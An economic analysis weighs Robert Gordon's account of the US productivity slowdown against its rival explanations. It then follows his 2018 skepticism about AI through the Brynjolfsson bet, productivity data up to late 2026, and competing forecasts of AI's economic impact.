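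Gordon also uses work by Fatih Guvenen and colleagues on multinationals that report American profits abroad. Their correction adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1994–2004, 0.25 points in 2004–08 and nothing in 2008–14. This makes the slowdown since 2008 larger, as Gordon says. It doesn't change the size of the slowdown if the boom is dated as ending in 2004, because the correction also averages 0.1 points a year over 2004–14.

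Free internet services also provide consumer surplus, the value of a good beyond its price, which GDP excludes by design. Someone who would pay $100 a year for an online map but gets it free receives $100 of surplus. Chad Syverson, an economist who reviewed the estimates in 2017, found that most would offset less than 0.1 points of the slowdown, but one plausible method gave 0.6. Gordon subtracts the 0.3 points found by Byrne and his co-authors from this 0.6, leaving 0.3, about a fifth of the 1.45-point fall after the revival. Even the full 0.6 would leave more than half of the fall unexplained.

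Gordon also argues that earlier inventions brought far more unmeasured value. Electric light, running water and the defeat of infectious disease were worth much more to people than they paid, so counting consumer surplus in every period would widen the gap between 1920–70 and 2006–16. Mokyr answers that those benefits took a century to arrive, while the smartphone took less than a decade. He also points out that phones do more than entertain, since they make shopping, commuting and dealing with officials easier. The relevant comparison is the surplus added per year, which neither estimates. Gordon's guess seems better to me if the earlier inventions include clean water and antibiotics.

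### Weak investment

The other rival explanation is that firms invested less. Net investment is what firms spend on buildings, machines and software beyond replacing what wears out. Gordon gives it as a share of the existing business capital stock, so it equals that stock's growth rate. It averaged 3.45 percent a year in 1950–86, 2.60 percent in 1987–2007 and 1.50 percent in 2010–15. Workers with less new equipment produce less than they otherwise would, so the decline certainly had some effect on productivity.

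Gordon argues that slow growth was also a cause of the weak investment. In the standard growth theory that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, because a firm that expects to sell little more next year has little reason to expand. Slower growth in hours worked then reduces investment without reducing the amount of capital per hour. Part of the fall from 3.45 to 1.50 percent therefore did not affect productivity.

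Slower technical progress also reduces investment, and the theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Leaving education aside:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour

If capital grows as fast as output and capital's share is about one-third, a usual round figure, each percentage point lost from total factor productivity growth eventually lowers growth in output per hour by 1.5 points. Mokyr quotes Gordon as putting total factor productivity growth at 1.03 percent a year in 1994–2004 and 0.4 percent in 2004–14. That fall of 0.63 points would lower growth in output per hour by about 0.95 points, roughly two-thirds of the 1.45 points lost after the revival.

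The dates don't match exactly, and an economy can take many years to reach the long run in Solow's model. But on this estimate, weak investment by itself, perhaps because of the financial crisis, could explain at most about a third of the slowdown, and slower growth in schooling would account for some of that third. Most of the slowdown comes from total factor productivity, which can also fall for reasons other than weaker innovation. Mokyr cites research that attributes the slowdown to declining competition among American firms.

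## What the paper expected of AI, and the record since

Gordon names four technologies as the most likely to raise productivity over the next 25 years: 3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI. He expects all of them to change productivity and jobs only gradually. His forecast doesn't include a growth rate, so it's hard to say exactly what would prove him wrong. The productivity revival of 1996–2006 is a rough yardstick, since AI would presumably have to do clearly better than computers did then to count as a revolution.

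### What Gordon saw in 2018

Much of Gordon's evidence concerns what machines could not yet do. He cites a 2016 *Consumer Reports* evaluation that found driverless cars could not cope with unmarked rural roads in the dark or get through parking lots without help. At a Pentagon robotics contest in June 2015, two dozen teams had their robots climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill, tasks that would take a person ten minutes at most. The winning robot took 45 minutes, and most of the others struggled badly. Factories had used robots since 1961, but Gordon, who plays a game of "find the robot", had yet to spot one in a shop, restaurant, hotel or hospital. He thought 3-D printing suited small batches, such as dental crowns, better than mass production.

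He treats AI as something already familiar. Computers were recognising callers' voices on customer-service lines, and Amazon was recommending books. By his reckoning AI had been replacing workers for at least two decades, including most travel agents, without any revolution in productivity. He also cites a McKinsey poll in which business leaders said that big data and advanced analytics had raised revenue or cut costs by less than 1 percent. (He dates the poll to 2016, but his footnote gives January 2015.)

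Gordon defines AI so broadly that it includes every purchase on an airline's website. The two decades he cites are therefore largely a record of ordinary software, and provide little evidence of how fast firms will adopt programs that can write reports or computer code.

Gordon calls the Oxford economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne the most vocal of the "job alarmists". By his account, they predicted in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within 20 years, yet the economy added 10.1 million jobs in the next four years. He also finds their list of occupations implausible. It shows 55 percent of airline pilots' jobs disappearing, though regulators had not begun to consider single-pilot flights, and 92 percent of retail sales jobs, though online shopping was only 8.5 percent of retail trade.

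This rebuttal is weaker than it looks. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning that computers could perhaps do the work within a decade or two, but they did not forecast how many jobs firms would cut. Gordon reads their figures for single occupations as shares of jobs lost, when they are probabilities that computers could take over the work. The 10.1 million new jobs are also limited evidence, because the economy was still recovering from the recession and four years is a small part of two decades. Still, he was right that being able to automate a job is a long way from automating it.

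Some of Gordon's observations are now out of date. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and later in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Gordon had expected long-distance truck drivers to be the first to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles.

Software has changed more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites evidence that AI models can complete increasingly long programming tasks. It also cites AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous, previously open question in mathematics. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (McAfee, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, confirmed to McAfee that AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work.

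Gordon's observation that computers were mainly working alongside radiologists has held up better. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report (Feng, 2026), Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can handle far more images with AI's help.

Gordon's forecast could still be right even if some of this evidence no longer holds. He may have underestimated what machines would soon be able to do but been right about how slowly businesses change.

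### Delay or weakness

The main counter-argument is that slow early results are normal for a powerful technology. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to train staff, redesign processes and reorganise departments. This work is an investment because it will help the firm produce more later, but accountants record only its cost. They don't count the improved organisation as output, as they would an office block built by the same employees.

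Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and 10 of them spend a year redesigning its operations around AI. The firm sells 90 units that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year everyone goes back to production, and the new methods let them make 105 units. Measured productivity jumps by almost 17 percent, though the firm is only 5 percent more productive than when it started. Total factor productivity is distorted further because statisticians don't count the new methods as part of the firm's capital, so they attribute the methods' contribution to technical progress.

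In March 2025, Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*) that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits. He expects AI to be much quicker because people can use it without special hardware or skills.

The J-curve is hard to test because a weak technology would also produce slow growth at first. Syverson says the early period of understated growth can last well beyond a decade, and that even persistently slow growth would not rule out an effect from AI. On that view, hardly any national productivity figure in the next few years could count against the theory.

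Evidence from inside firms could show sooner whether the gains from AI are delayed or AI is weak. If the gains are delayed, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that waited, and then keep their lead. If AI is weak, firms will keep paying for reorganisation and get little back.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described three groups of firms to Feng. Most have not yet adopted AI on a large scale. Others have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10 percent are getting large gains from it. These groups look like firms at different points on a J-curve. But the 10 percent may be firms whose work suits AI, in which case the rest won't necessarily follow.

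### The bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon $400 that nonfarm business productivity will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because, by his figures, growth had averaged only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s.

Gordon had not changed his mind by March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he told Marketplace, adding that recent inventions were minor compared with the change from horses to trucks. He doubted that AI could automate enough work tasks to make much difference to the economy, though he said he would be happy to be surprised.

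So far he is losing. The latest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), came out on 5 November:

| Nonfarm business productivity | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but quarterly rates vary a lot. The rate was 1.4 percent in the first quarter and 2.1 percent in the second.

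The bet covers ten years, of which 6.75 have passed. Ignoring compounding, which makes little difference here, the remaining 3.25 years need to supply the following:

1.8 × 10 = 18 points of growth needed

2.2 × 6.75 = 14.85 points so far

(18 − 14.85) ÷ 3.25 = about 1.0 percent a year

Gordon therefore wins the bet only if growth averages less than about 1.0 percent until the end of 2029. Even a return to the 1.1 percent he gave for the 2010s would probably lose him the bet. The threshold was slightly higher in the summer, at about 1.2 percent, because Furman then put the average since 2019 at 2.1 percent.

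Revisions could still change the average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 2.1 percent in September, before an annual update raised the estimates for 2024 and 2025. A bad recession could change it more. In Metaculus's Long Bets series, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning as of August 2026, which seems low to me given the arithmetic.

The bet uses the nonfarm business series and the paper uses the total-economy one, so the 2.2 percent growth rate is not directly comparable with Gordon's 0.97 percent for 2006–16. In the nonfarm series, growth is 0.7 points higher than in 2007–19 and back to its average since 1947. That increase is close to the 0.88 points the economy gained in the computer boom. But the bet counts growth from any cause, so Gordon could lose it and still be right about AI.

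### Whether AI explains the pickup

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise productivity. In February 2026, The Decoder reported his estimate that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and he argued in the *Financial Times* that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3 percent. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was unconvinced, saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026), echoing Solow's remark about computers.

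The timing of the faster growth does not fit Brynjolfsson's argument well. Syverson traces it to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when investment in AI was still small. He notes that Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often as the pandemic eased. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Productivity growth was fastest in 2024, yet in March 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6 percent of American companies were using the technology. Adoption has grown rapidly since, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

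Rock told McAfee that the AI now appearing in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new. This fits the dates better. If he is right, Gordon dismissed AI in 2018 just as firms were making the investments that would later pay off. But supporting Rock's suggestion would require evidence that the firms or industries that adopted those earlier systems were the ones that sped up.

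Syverson has tried something like this for AI in general. He calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because it improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit puts him on "thin statistical ice".

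*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the differences between sectors to staffing rather than new technology. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. As they later shed the surplus, output per hour rose.

There are also signs that underlying efficiency has barely improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a productivity series that removes the effect of running people and machines harder in good times. According to Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, that measure grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. Frey compares this with an annual rate of 1.8 percent for the last quarter alone, but the official figure for the full year is 2.4 percent, so the gap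 is wider than Frey makes it. However, the bank adjusts total factor productivity, which also excludes the effect of new equipment, and that may explain part of the gap. Mihov similarly found that total factor productivity did not account for the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025.

Furman thinks AI may have added around 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, which seems about right on this evidence. The pickup of 0.7 points a year over 6.75 years comes to nearly 5 points, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of it.

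Gordon's forecast about jobs has also held so far. Syverson reports that early studies find remarkably little effect on employment in either direction. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but expect most of the adjustment to come later. Earlier booms of this kind raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and Syverson says the economy absorbed them easily. He is less confident that it could absorb gains of 5 to 10 percent a year.

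### What forecasters expect now

Frey, whom Gordon had called an alarmist in 2018, now expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. He argues that computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and that people could generally trust the results. AI drafts may be wrong in plausible ways, so an expert has to check them, and this "verification tax" uses up some of the time saved. Frey's example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing fake citations generated by AI. Opposing counsel found the errors.

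Frey supports this with two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 percent, in standard work that was easy to check. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI. The second result is weak evidence about current AI, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 and AI has improved greatly since. Frey argues more convincingly that someone must be accountable for a court filing or a bank transfer, and that courts, insurers and regulators change more slowly than software.

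Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made one of the lowest forecasts in 2024. His formula is simple:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would take on 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a median estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much, because they made different assumptions about how many tasks AI would take on and how much it would save, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Acemoglu still thinks most research overstates the gains because it tests AI on easy, well-defined tasks, Fortune reported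 in June 2026.

Furman expects labour productivity to grow around 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent. The improvement would be about as large as the computer boom's, and is probably the largest that would still count as "gradual", the word Gordon used.

Many people in the AI industry expect far more. Amodei has suggested economic growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

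Moll and Imas are the sceptics in that argument, yet their baseline of 4 to 5 percent GDP growth is far above anything Gordon foresaw. Hours worked in nonfarm business have grown by only 0.4 percent a year since 2019. If hours across the economy grow at that rate, productivity would have to grow by about 3.6 to 4.6 percent a year to reach the baseline, well above its pace in the best fifty years of Gordon's record.
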